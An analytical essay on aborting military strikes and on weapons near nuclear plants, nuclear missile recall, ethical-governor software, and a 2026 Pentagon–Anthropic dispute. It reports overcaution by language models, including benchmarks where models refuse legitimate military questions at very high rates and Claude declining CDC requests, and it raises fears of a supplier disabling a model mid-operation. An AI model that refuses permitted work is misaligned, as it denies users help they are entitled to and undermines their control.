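A running reactor splits uranium atoms into fragments that are far more radioactive than the original fuel. These fragments keep producing heat after the reactor shuts down. Bushehr's reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. Based on textbook percentages, it would still produce roughly 200 megawatts in the first seconds after a shutdown, 40 an hour later and 15 after a day. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. So operators who shut down a reactor when they hear explosions still need power, pumps and water to make it safe.

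A reactor that has been off for years produces much less heat, so the staff at Zaporizhzhia would have far more time to restore cooling than the staff at Bushehr or Barakah.

| | Operating reactor | Used-fuel pool | Enrichment hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it holds | Hot, intensely radioactive fuel | Often several years' worth of used fuel, under water | Uranium, mostly as a gas |
| What could cause a release | Damage to the reactor, or loss of cooling | Loss of water | Damage to pipes or containers |
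| Time to respond after cooling fails | Often hours | Usually days, if the pool doesn't leak | No cooling needed |
| Likely reach | Up to hundreds of kilometers | Also potentially very far | Mostly the site and its surroundings |

Enrichment plants handle uranium before it has been in a reactor, so they contain almost none of the dangerous fragments that fission produces. The main danger from the uranium gas is chemical, because it forms toxic and corrosive compounds when it reacts with moist air. These can kill people in the building but are unlikely to force a city to evacuate.

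Grossi told the UN Security Council in June 2025 that a direct hit on Bushehr could require people up to several hundred kilometers away to evacuate, shelter or take iodine tablets. In March 2026, he warned that areas "as large or larger than major cities" might need to be evacuated, according to The National (2026). Radiation readings were normal after the strikes on enrichment sites, but those sites aren't reactors, so the readings aren't evidence of what would happen if a missile hit an operating reactor.

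### Why ordinary estimates fit badly

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar near an operating reactor, and a serious release would eventually kill 2,000 people (all numbers here are invented). If the chance of a release is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. At 1 in 1,000, it is 2, and at 1 in 100, it is 20. A commander who may approve strikes with up to five expected casualties could approve this one at the first two probabilities but not at the third.

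Nobody has enough experience of missiles landing near reactors to know which of those probabilities is right, so the decision depends on an analyst's rough guess.

An average can also make very different strikes look the same. An expected death toll of 2 could describe an attack that will almost certainly kill two guards, or one that will probably kill nobody but might contaminate a region. Approving strikes one at a time can also obscure the cumulative risk. If each strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a release, a campaign of 100 strikes has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one, even if every strike passes its own check.

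A casualty count also misses much of the damage. About 160,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, while officials have linked more than 2,000 to the strain of evacuation and displacement. An estimate that counted only radiation deaths would have made the accident look minor. Contamination can also last for decades. Half of the cesium-137 that a reactor releases remains after 30 years, and an eighth remains after 90.

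The best argument for Article 56 is that the commander doesn't have to multiply a guessed probability by a guessed death toll and compare the result with the value of a radar. Its test is whether an attack may cause a release with severe losses. Sofaer was right that the article can protect an important military target, but its exceptions already allow attacks on the targets that matter most to military operations. The ordinary weighing he preferred is also least reliable for the harm such a release would cause.

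### Turning a weapon away from a plant

An operator may discover while the weapon is in flight that a target identified as a warehouse houses a nuclear power plant's backup generators. The operator must then cancel the attack if it may release radiation and cause severe losses.

Near a nuclear plant, how the operator stops an attack matters more than usual. If the target is 350 meters from a reactor, a loitering munition flying at 50 meters a second can cover that distance in 7 seconds, and a cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second can cover it in 1.4. A turn in the wrong direction could bring the weapon over the plant before anyone can correct it. Crashing the weapon immediately might be acceptable over farmland, but here it could bring down a live warhead on a cooling pump.

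Planners can deal with most of this risk before launch by choosing an approach and a crash site that keep the weapon away from the plant. They can also give an autonomous weapon a forbidden area that covers the whole site and a wide margin around it. This works better than teaching the software to recognize reactors, because a shed full of switchgear is harder to recognize than a domed reactor. The forbidden area has to apply to aborted attacks as well as completed ones.

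### Why nobody can recall a nuclear missile

A bomber crew can turn back at any time before releasing its weapons, but ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines cannot turn back. Bruce Blair, an expert on US nuclear command quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), said that crews would carry out a launch order in "a minute or so". Land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarines within 15, and Blair said the order could not be reversed.

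A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel from the United States to Russia, but its engines burn for only the first five, according to Allen and Levin (2024) in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. After that, it follows an arc like a thrown stone and can't turn around, even with a perfect radio link. A command could at most destroy the missile, send it off course while the engines are still burning, or disarm the warhead.

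The missiles in service have no such command. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, call this a deliberate choice. Missiles on test flights usually carry a destruct mechanism in case they stray off course. But the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put one on operational missiles because the Soviet Union might find a way to destroy them all in flight. Its commander, Thomas Power, objected that a recall mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapons.

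### Should missiles have a destruct command?

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if one of them had a nuclear accident, it would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that neither the treaty nor later talks had led the US government to deploy any means of doing this to a missile in flight. He searched archives and questioned former officials but could not find even an official study of the idea. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 opinion piece *‘In Too Deep’ on Weapons* had proposed the idea before him, calling for every nuclear power to install destruct devices by mutual agreement.

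Frankel's proposal was meant to deal with accidental and unauthorized launches. Only people with the authority to order a launch could order a missile's destruction. At lower levels of command, different people would control launching and destroying missiles, so that a rogue officer could not do both.

He also thought that disarming the warhead would not be enough. If one missile were flying toward Moscow by mistake, the Soviet government would need to see that it was gone, because it would find it very hard to believe a message from Washington saying that the warhead was harmless. The owner would therefore have to warn the other side, tell it where to look, and destroy the missile in a way that the other side's sensors could confirm.

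Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government on nuclear weapons for decades, favored such controls from 1980 onward. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (Garwin, 1997) describes a version for submarines in which a missile would destroy itself after launch unless the national command had authorized the launch. This would stop an unauthorized missile even if nobody noticed the mistake, whereas in Frankel's scheme the missile keeps flying until somebody notices and acts. Garwin wanted the United States to install controls on its own missiles and pay for them on Russia's.

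The oldest objection to a destruct function is that an enemy might use it to destroy the missiles in flight. Both the country that owns the missiles and its enemy may then doubt that the country could retaliate. Frankel answered that leaders could permanently switch off the function once they had irrevocably decided on war. Allen and Levin argue that secure communications have improved enormously since the Cold War. They may be right, but a missile can stay in service for 50 years, and nobody can promise that a code will stay secure for that long. Garwin's version has a different weakness, because a submarine could not get the authorization if its government had been destroyed, and it is partly meant to retaliate in that situation.

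Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity, but he found that they disliked it less than they disliked locks that stop a captain from firing.

Leaders might also launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds. Frankel estimated that a destruct command would give them about 20 more minutes to find out whether a warning of attack was real. He thought this could make a threat to launch on warning more believable, and so deter an attack. He thought it unrealistic that leaders would play "chicken" with missiles in flight, but his evidence was 40 years of Cold War history in which no leader had that option.

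The proposal is much stronger for a single unauthorized missile than for a large launch ordered on a false alarm. With one missile, the owner can call the other side, explain, and destroy the missile. With hundreds, the other government would see them rising within about a minute and have to decide whether to fire back before knowing whether they would be destroyed as promised. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was false, and his doubt was useful because nobody had launched yet.

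Allen and Levin found that in 2024 the United States still could not destroy its own nuclear missiles in flight. They want the country to include this ability in the program that is replacing its land-based missiles.

### What falls to the ground

A nuclear weapon that doesn't complete its mission can still contaminate land. On January 17, 1966, a US B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refueling plane above the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but the blasts spread plutonium over roughly two square kilometers of farms and scrubland. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to South Carolina, and decades later Spain still had to fence off some of the land.

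Two years later, another B-52 caught fire near the US air base at Thule in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice with four bombs on board. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered plutonium across the ice. The United States soon ended its routine alert flights by nuclear-armed bombers.

Nobody had ordered an abort in either case, and designers have since made accidental explosions of this type less likely. The accidents are still good evidence that a weapon can release plutonium even when its safeguards prevent a nuclear explosion. That happened both times, and people had to clean up the plutonium, which is most dangerous when inhaled as dust.

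The risk of releasing radiation hardly affects the decision to abort a missile on its way to a city, because contaminating a few square kilometers of land does far less harm than a nuclear explosion. Frankel proposed destroying missiles far above the atmosphere to reduce the effects on the ground. The risk matters more for a damaged bomber or a missile that has gone off course in peacetime. Stopping either one immediately could contaminate a village with plutonium, so the best choice may be to keep it flying until it is over deep water or empty land, if the crew or controllers still can.

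### Missiles with a reactor on board

Russia has been developing two nuclear-powered weapons that can also carry nuclear warheads. One is Burevestnik, a cruise missile. Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said it flew 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours during a test in October 2025. Norway confirmed the launch, but the distance and duration are Russian claims. The other is Poseidon, a huge underwater drone. President Vladimir Putin announced the same month that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

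Russia has not disclosed whether anyone can redirect or stop either weapon after launch. A 15-hour Burevestnik flight would give leaders far longer to reconsider than a ballistic missile does. But even an unarmed Burevestnik has a reactor that becomes intensely radioactive as it runs, and the missile has to come down at the end of every flight. Aborting the flight would only change where the reactor lands. Aborting Poseidon would likewise only change where its reactor ends up, which would be on the seabed or a beach.

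Recovering the wreckage is also dangerous. In August 2019, an explosion off Russia's northern coast killed at least five specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. US officials concluded that Russia had been recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed after an earlier test. Russia described the accident as a test of a rocket engine with a radioactive power source.

An operator who doubts an ordinary drone's target can usually abort the attack before resolving the doubt. The controllers of a nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile in flight would need to know where it would come down before ordering an abort. The safest action might be to let it fly on to a remote stretch of ocean, as long as it remained under control.

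### What governments have promised

Nobody can stop a nuclear missile after launch, so humans have to exercise control beforehand. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep that control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea.

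| Statement | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start and to end nuclear use |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
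| US defense act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human actions |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive role for human involvement and judgment |

The 2024 joint statement with China covers only the decision itself. The American and allied wording also covers "informing" that decision, which includes the warnings and options that reach a president. A leader who personally orders a launch because software has wrongly reported an attack would still satisfy the joint statement. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) lists automation bias and false confidence in AI-processed data among the dangers that remain even with a human in the loop.

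The US president can order forces to stop launching nuclear missiles but cannot affect those already in the air. In practice, then, the US promise on ending nuclear use does not guarantee that a strike can be aborted after launch.

None of these promises is a treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the provision in the defense act is a statement of policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that the Biden White House went further in 2024 and prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. A later president can change such a rule without congressional approval. The Trump administration reaffirmed the general policy in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

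International efforts have added few binding rules. A draft of the 2023 political declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to adopt policies ensuring that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and were not discussing any.

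The wider nuclear arms control framework has weakened too. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and a major review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, a November 2026 paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, still considers AI one of the more promising subjects for cooperation. It notes that governments can fairly easily disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, although they have not yet formally renounced them.

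A small sign of progress came that month, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). For nuclear weapons, a useful first step would be to extend the 2024 promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader, because a mistake in them can't be corrected after launch.

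## Who decides when the machine judges a strike too risky?

Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In conventional war, software already calls off some attacks on its own. These aborts have been simple so far and caused little argument. That would change if software began judging how much danger a strike poses to civilians, because the officer in charge might disagree with its assessment.

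### Weapons that already hold back

The Storm Shadow cruise missile compares the view from its thermal camera with a stored picture of the target. If the two don't match and the risk to civilians is high, the missile reportedly flies to a crash point that planners chose beforehand. Nobody can redirect the missile after launch, so nobody can override the abort.

This check helps when the missile has gone off course or when smoke hides the target. It does little to catch a mistake in the target file. At Minab, the school stood where planners expected a building, so a missile with this kind of camera and a recent picture would probably have matched the school to the picture and continued.

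Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and normally does not fire at those heading for empty ground. This is mainly to save interceptors, which cost far more than the rockets. If Iron Dome wrongly holds fire, a rocket may hit a house, whereas the target survives if Storm Shadow wrongly aborts.

Storm Shadow compares pictures and Iron Dome predicts a landing point, and an engineer can test both against a known right answer. Neither system weighs the number of civilians an attack would kill against what the attack would achieve.

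### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon that weighs civilian harm comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", software between a drone's control system and its weapons. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

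When the control system proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks whether the identification of the target is certain enough, using a threshold that planners set before the mission.
3. It checks the attack against every active prohibition from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
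4. It checks whether the mission's rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack this target. If they don't, the drone holds fire.
5. It looks for the way of attacking that would do the least harm, and decides whether that harm is acceptable.

Step 4 is stricter than the law. Arkin's drone fires only if the law permits the attack and its orders require it.

In the last step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. It discards any that would break a prohibition, such as one that would damage a hospital, and estimates the deaths and damage from the rest. If even the best release point would do too much harm, it switches to a less powerful weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack and the drone continues its mission.

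The amount of collateral damage the governor permits depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. It permits none for a target rated 1 and up to a high level for a target rated 5. Arkin's team invented these values for a demonstration, but any working version would need something similar, and a person would have to supply the rating. A commander who rated every target 5 would in effect remove the limit, although the software would still search for the least harmful option.

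The team tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation program. The simulated drone's control system tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one mission, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the rules counted the cemetery as protected cultural property. The scene copied a real case from 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

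In the other mission, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings. It allowed the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

These tests showed that software can apply written rules consistently, but not that a drone can recognize a cemetery, a taxi or a fighter in a real war. The researchers stated that they were assuming accurate identification, which they expected to become possible. In the case of the minibus beside the truck, identification is most of the difficulty. The governor's calculation could help the people in the minibus only if the system had first identified the vehicle and estimated roughly how many people were in it.

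### How a person overrules the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) sets different conditions for stopping an attack and for forcing one. A single operator can immediately stop the drone from firing, using the console. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin compared this control to a big red "don't shoot" button.

To force an attack that the governor has refused, two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a separate coded authorization. The software first shows the operator every rule the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator has to acknowledge each one. If the override goes through, the system records it and immediately notifies lawyers in the US military and "International Authorities". Arkin and his colleagues hoped the prospect of this report would make people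 think harder.

As in close air support, stopping an attack is easier than starting one. The researchers also doubted whether the power to force an attack should exist, writing that it "may be wise to omit it entirely" so that the drone could err only by not firing.

The published logic appears to contain a mistake, because an override reverses whatever the governor currently decides. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the drone. If the governor then changes its decision to "do not fire", the override would reverse that too and permit the attack again. The requirement for two people might prevent this in practice, but a separate command that always means stop would be safer.

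The 2009 experiment tested only the advice that an operator receives before a mission, not the override. A researcher played an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right duties and prohibitions in both scenarios. The team left the question of whether such advice makes people obey the law of war more often to future work.

### Refusing only plainly protected targets

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed a much narrower kind of refusal, which they call "minimally-just" autonomy. Their weapon would look for signs that a target is plainly protected, such as a red cross, and break off the attack if it found one. It would not judge proportionality or decide whether an attack is worthwhile, and a person would still choose the target.

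Recognizing the emblem is far easier for software, because the emblem has a standard shape and color and nobody has to estimate casualties or rate a target's importance. There is also less to argue about, since few officers would claim a right to bomb a marked hospital.

A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy, but normally only after the other side has given a warning and allowed reasonable time for the abuse to stop. So if a weapon unexpectedly detects a red cross in its last ten seconds, a firm refusal to strike is very unlikely to prevent a lawful attack that can't wait.

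Most civilians have no emblem, so the proposal could save an ambulance that pulls up beside a truck, but not a minibus. It also works only if the weapon's camera can see the emblem. In 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found that the crew could not readily see a recognized medical emblem on the building at night. The hospital's coordinates were on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list. A weapon programmed not to attack any coordinates on that list would have been more useful that night than one that looked for red crosses.

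An enemy might also paint red crosses on military trucks. The law of war prohibits this, but a weapon that never attacks vehicles marked this way would give the enemy more reason to do it. Even so, an army loses much less by missing a few chances to attack trucks than by bombing a hospital.

### Four ways to divide the authority

When the danger is less obvious, an army has to decide how much weight to give the software's assessment. For example, the software on the drone above the road reports a minibus beside the truck. If the report is correct, attacking would kill the passengers. But the software may have misidentified a shed as a minibus, with the truck about to fire rockets at a village.

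If the software rates a strike as too risky, it could warn the operator but continue the attack unless the operator stops it. It could instead block the strike until one person overrides it, or require two people to do so. It could also block the strike with no override allowed.

The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen after 100 alarms, 90 true and 10 false. In this example, people react in time to half of the alarms, and a person who reacts chooses correctly 80 percent of the time. Where two people must agree to attack, they judge independently and are as quick as one person.

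| What the software does | If nobody reacts in time | Minibuses hit, out of 90 | Attackers spared, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | The attack continues | 54 | 1 |
| Refuses unless one person overrules it | The attack stops | 9 | 6 |
| Refuses unless two people overrule it | The attack stops | About 2 | About 7 |
| Refuses finally | The attack stops | 0 | 10 |

What happens when nobody reacts makes the biggest difference. Having the machine refuse a strike unless one person overrules it, rather than only advise against it, saves 45 minibuses and spares five more attackers. Requiring two people to overrule the refusal saves about seven more minibuses and spares about one more attacker.

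These results depend heavily on the quality of the software. If only 10 of the 100 alarms were true, software that only advised the crew would lead to 6 minibuses hit and 9 attackers spared. Software that refused to strike unless one person overruled it would reduce the minibuses hit to 1 but spare 54 attackers. Crews would soon overrule it without looking, and so ignore the true alarms too. An army therefore needs to know how often its software is wrong before deciding how much authority to give the software.

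The benefit of a second person also depends on whether they judge independently of the first. If the second person always agrees with the first, the number of minibuses hit goes back up to 9. Pairs did no better than individuals in the flight simulator experiments by Skitka and colleagues. Showing the second person the video before they hear the first person's opinion might help, though it would take time.

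Requiring the second person to be a superior gives the decision more authority but may not make it more accurate. The superior may not have the drone's video and may learn about the minibus only from the operator who wants to attack. If the call takes 20 seconds, the truck may already have fired. A superior's approval makes more sense when the dispute is about whether destroying the truck is worth the risk than when it is about whether the minibus exists.

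Making the machine's refusal final is the only option that prevents every strike it correctly judges too risky. It also leaves the village undefended whenever the machine refuses by mistake, at least until another weapon arrives. The people who set the software's rules would have made that choice without knowing about the village.

For a drone that can circle, the best starting point seems to be for the machine to refuse the strike unless one person overrules it. The operator can use the extra minute to look again, and for many of the attackers in the last column, refusal would delay the strike by only that minute. The system should record every override, as Arkin wanted, because people make fewer automation errors when they know they will have to account for their decisions. For marked hospitals and sites on a no-strike list, it is justified to require two people to overrule the refusal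 or to make it final, because correct alarms matter more there and urgent exceptions are rare.

An interceptor defending a city against a ballistic missile needs a different rule. Stopping the interception lets the missile through, and the crew has no time to contest the software's decision. The software should warn the crew if the target may be an airliner, but it should block the launch on its own only if the evidence for doing so is very reliable.

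### May an AI supplier build in refusals?

The officers in these examples belong to the same army, but an AI company outside the chain of command can also influence whether military software refuses a task, through the model's training or the terms of a contract. The company does this months in advance, without knowing the target or surroundings of any particular strike.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, fought publicly over limits on the military's use of Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District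 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department. He set a deadline of February 27. The company refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier it considers a danger to military systems.

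#### The two sides

The Pentagon's main argument was that the law and the chain of command should limit the use of force, and that a company should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement was unworkable for a weapon, because an air defense crew with six seconds to react has no time to call a company.

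Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which he said raised concern that the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

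Anthropic mainly argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic also denied having any way to interfere. Its restriction on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. Once a government customer has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't shut it down, change it or read what users type into it. The government version has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but it can't block anything and Anthropic doesn't see the scores.

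The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this evidence undisputed, and the government backed away from its claim about backdoor access. That settles the question of a remote off switch in Anthropic's favor. The Pentagon also worries that a supplier shapes each new version through training and that the customer may not notice what has changed, which the finding doesn't fully address. A government lawyer argued in July that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department can't inspect them the way it inspects hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). Anthropic replied that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it.

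The record contains one clear case of Claude refusing government work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version, which was meant for the public, declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals were accidental, but they show how a safeguard for one group of users can get in the way of another.

#### Two courts, two answers

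On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that the label did not fit the law behind it, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product in a way that could deny its use, whatever the motive. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but reasoned that the company trains each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.

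Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive sabotage and argued that it was never meant for a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

If the supplier's motive is irrelevant, as the majority reasoned, a company could presumably be excluded for openly training a model to refuse certain strikes, as well as for its contract terms. Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions seems more useful for safety. A commander can plan around a refusal that the supplier has disclosed and the army has tested, but a hidden one could first appear during a battle.

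#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI keeps control of its safety software. This leaves room for built-in refusals. The agreement also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

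That condition may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A change in the directive could also change what the clause prohibits, even if the contract stayed the same.

Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticizing a competitor hours after losing a customer to it, so his opinion is weak evidence. A case in which OpenAI's software refused a military request would be better evidence, especially if it showed how the Pentagon responded, but neither organization has published one.

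#### The June order

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarizes the rule as requiring prior approval for any of these actions.

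The White House memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier could no longer withdraw a model on its own, even over safety concerns. A good reason for this is that a company switching off a targeting system during an attack might leave soldiers undefended, or leave a weapon in the air with nobody able to redirect it. The company would also know much less about the situation than the people using the system.

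The order is less clear about refusals built into the model before delivery. Such a refusal doesn't disable or modify anything after delivery, and the government could approve it in advance. But "prevent use of" is broad enough to cover a model that declines to plan a certain kind of strike. OpenAI's control over its safety software could also conflict with the order if the company can change that software without approval.

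A sensible approach would let suppliers deliver a model with known refusals and let the military decide who may overrule those refusals. The supplier would share what it knows about the model's weaknesses, and officers would keep control during an operation. This would not satisfy a company that objects to a use altogether, but that company can decline to sell the model.

#### Where matters stand

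On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, although Judge Lin has set aside the other designation. Either case may have limited practical effect, because the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, MeriTalk reports.

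### How often do language models refuse military tasks?

The measured rates range from almost zero to almost 100 percent, depending mostly on the questions.

The highest refusal rates appear in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that soldiers might ask and that a model might refuse as unsafe. Among 31 public models, outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent of the questions and GPT 5.2 95.2 percent.

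The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so a soldier would not see these refusal rates in normal work. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they argue that such models should never refuse a legitimate question. Their results suggest this is hard to achieve, since one of the company's military models refused 96.7 percent of the questions.

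*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of them, or about nine questions. The refused questions often contained words such as "engage" or "hostile intent", even though they were about following the rules.

The best models in that test still chose the wrong answer about 5 percent of the time, and the worst about 19 percent. One question was about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. A model that confidently picks the wrong rule could do more harm than one that refuses, because the officer may not notice the mistake.

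A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the answers a model does give comply with the law. An army therefore can't identify the most lawful model by picking the one that refuses most, and a supplier can't prove its model is safe by pointing to its refusals.

Models do better when a request is openly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts requesting help to violate the law of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent, and the best refused more than 98 percent. These refusals would be worth keeping in a military model, since no lawful operation needs such help.

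But the prompts made the violation obvious. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) highlights the harder cases between clearly legal and clearly illegal, and the minibus is one of them. An officer's request that a model plan a strike on a military truck is ordinary, and it gives no grounds for refusal unless a person or sensor also reports that a minibus has stopped beside the truck.

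## Should a weapon ever carry on after a human says stop?

Software that wrongly refuses to stop an attack may kill people whom somebody was trying to spare, whereas the army usually gets another chance at a target if the software wrongly refuses to attack. Arkin's design reflects this difference, because his drone could refuse to fire but a single operator could halt it at once. Hardly anyone has argued for a weapon that can refuse a human's order to stop, although several arguments for autonomous weapons partly support one.

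### When does a weapon disregard an order?

Some weapons cannot receive a stop order after launch. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile for areas without communications. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile. It then looks for a target by itself, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, thinks firing it involves the same accountable human decision as firing today's AIM-120 missile, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker.

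Designers could also require confirmation before a weapon stops. The system might check that the order is genuine, or the operator might have to repeat it or get a second person to agree. The length of the check matters, because in two seconds a slow loitering munition travels 100 meters and a cruise missile 500. If the check takes longer than the time left before impact, the people near the target are no better off than if the weapon had rejected the order.

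A weapon disregards an order to stop only if it receives the order, verifies it, can still stop, and carries on anyway.

No government appears to have publicly defended building a weapon that continues after a human orders it to stop, though an obscure position paper may have done so. American and British policy leaves room for weapons that nobody can stop, but that is different from allowing a weapon to ignore a stop command. China lists "cannot be terminated" among the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon.

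Deveraux (2026), who wants more autonomy in weapons, argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that the Pentagon should not fixate on what operators can do after they activate a weapon. He would rely on trained staff, limits set before the attack, and commanders who answer for the result. His argument supports worrying less about the abort control, but it does not justify letting a weapon ignore it.

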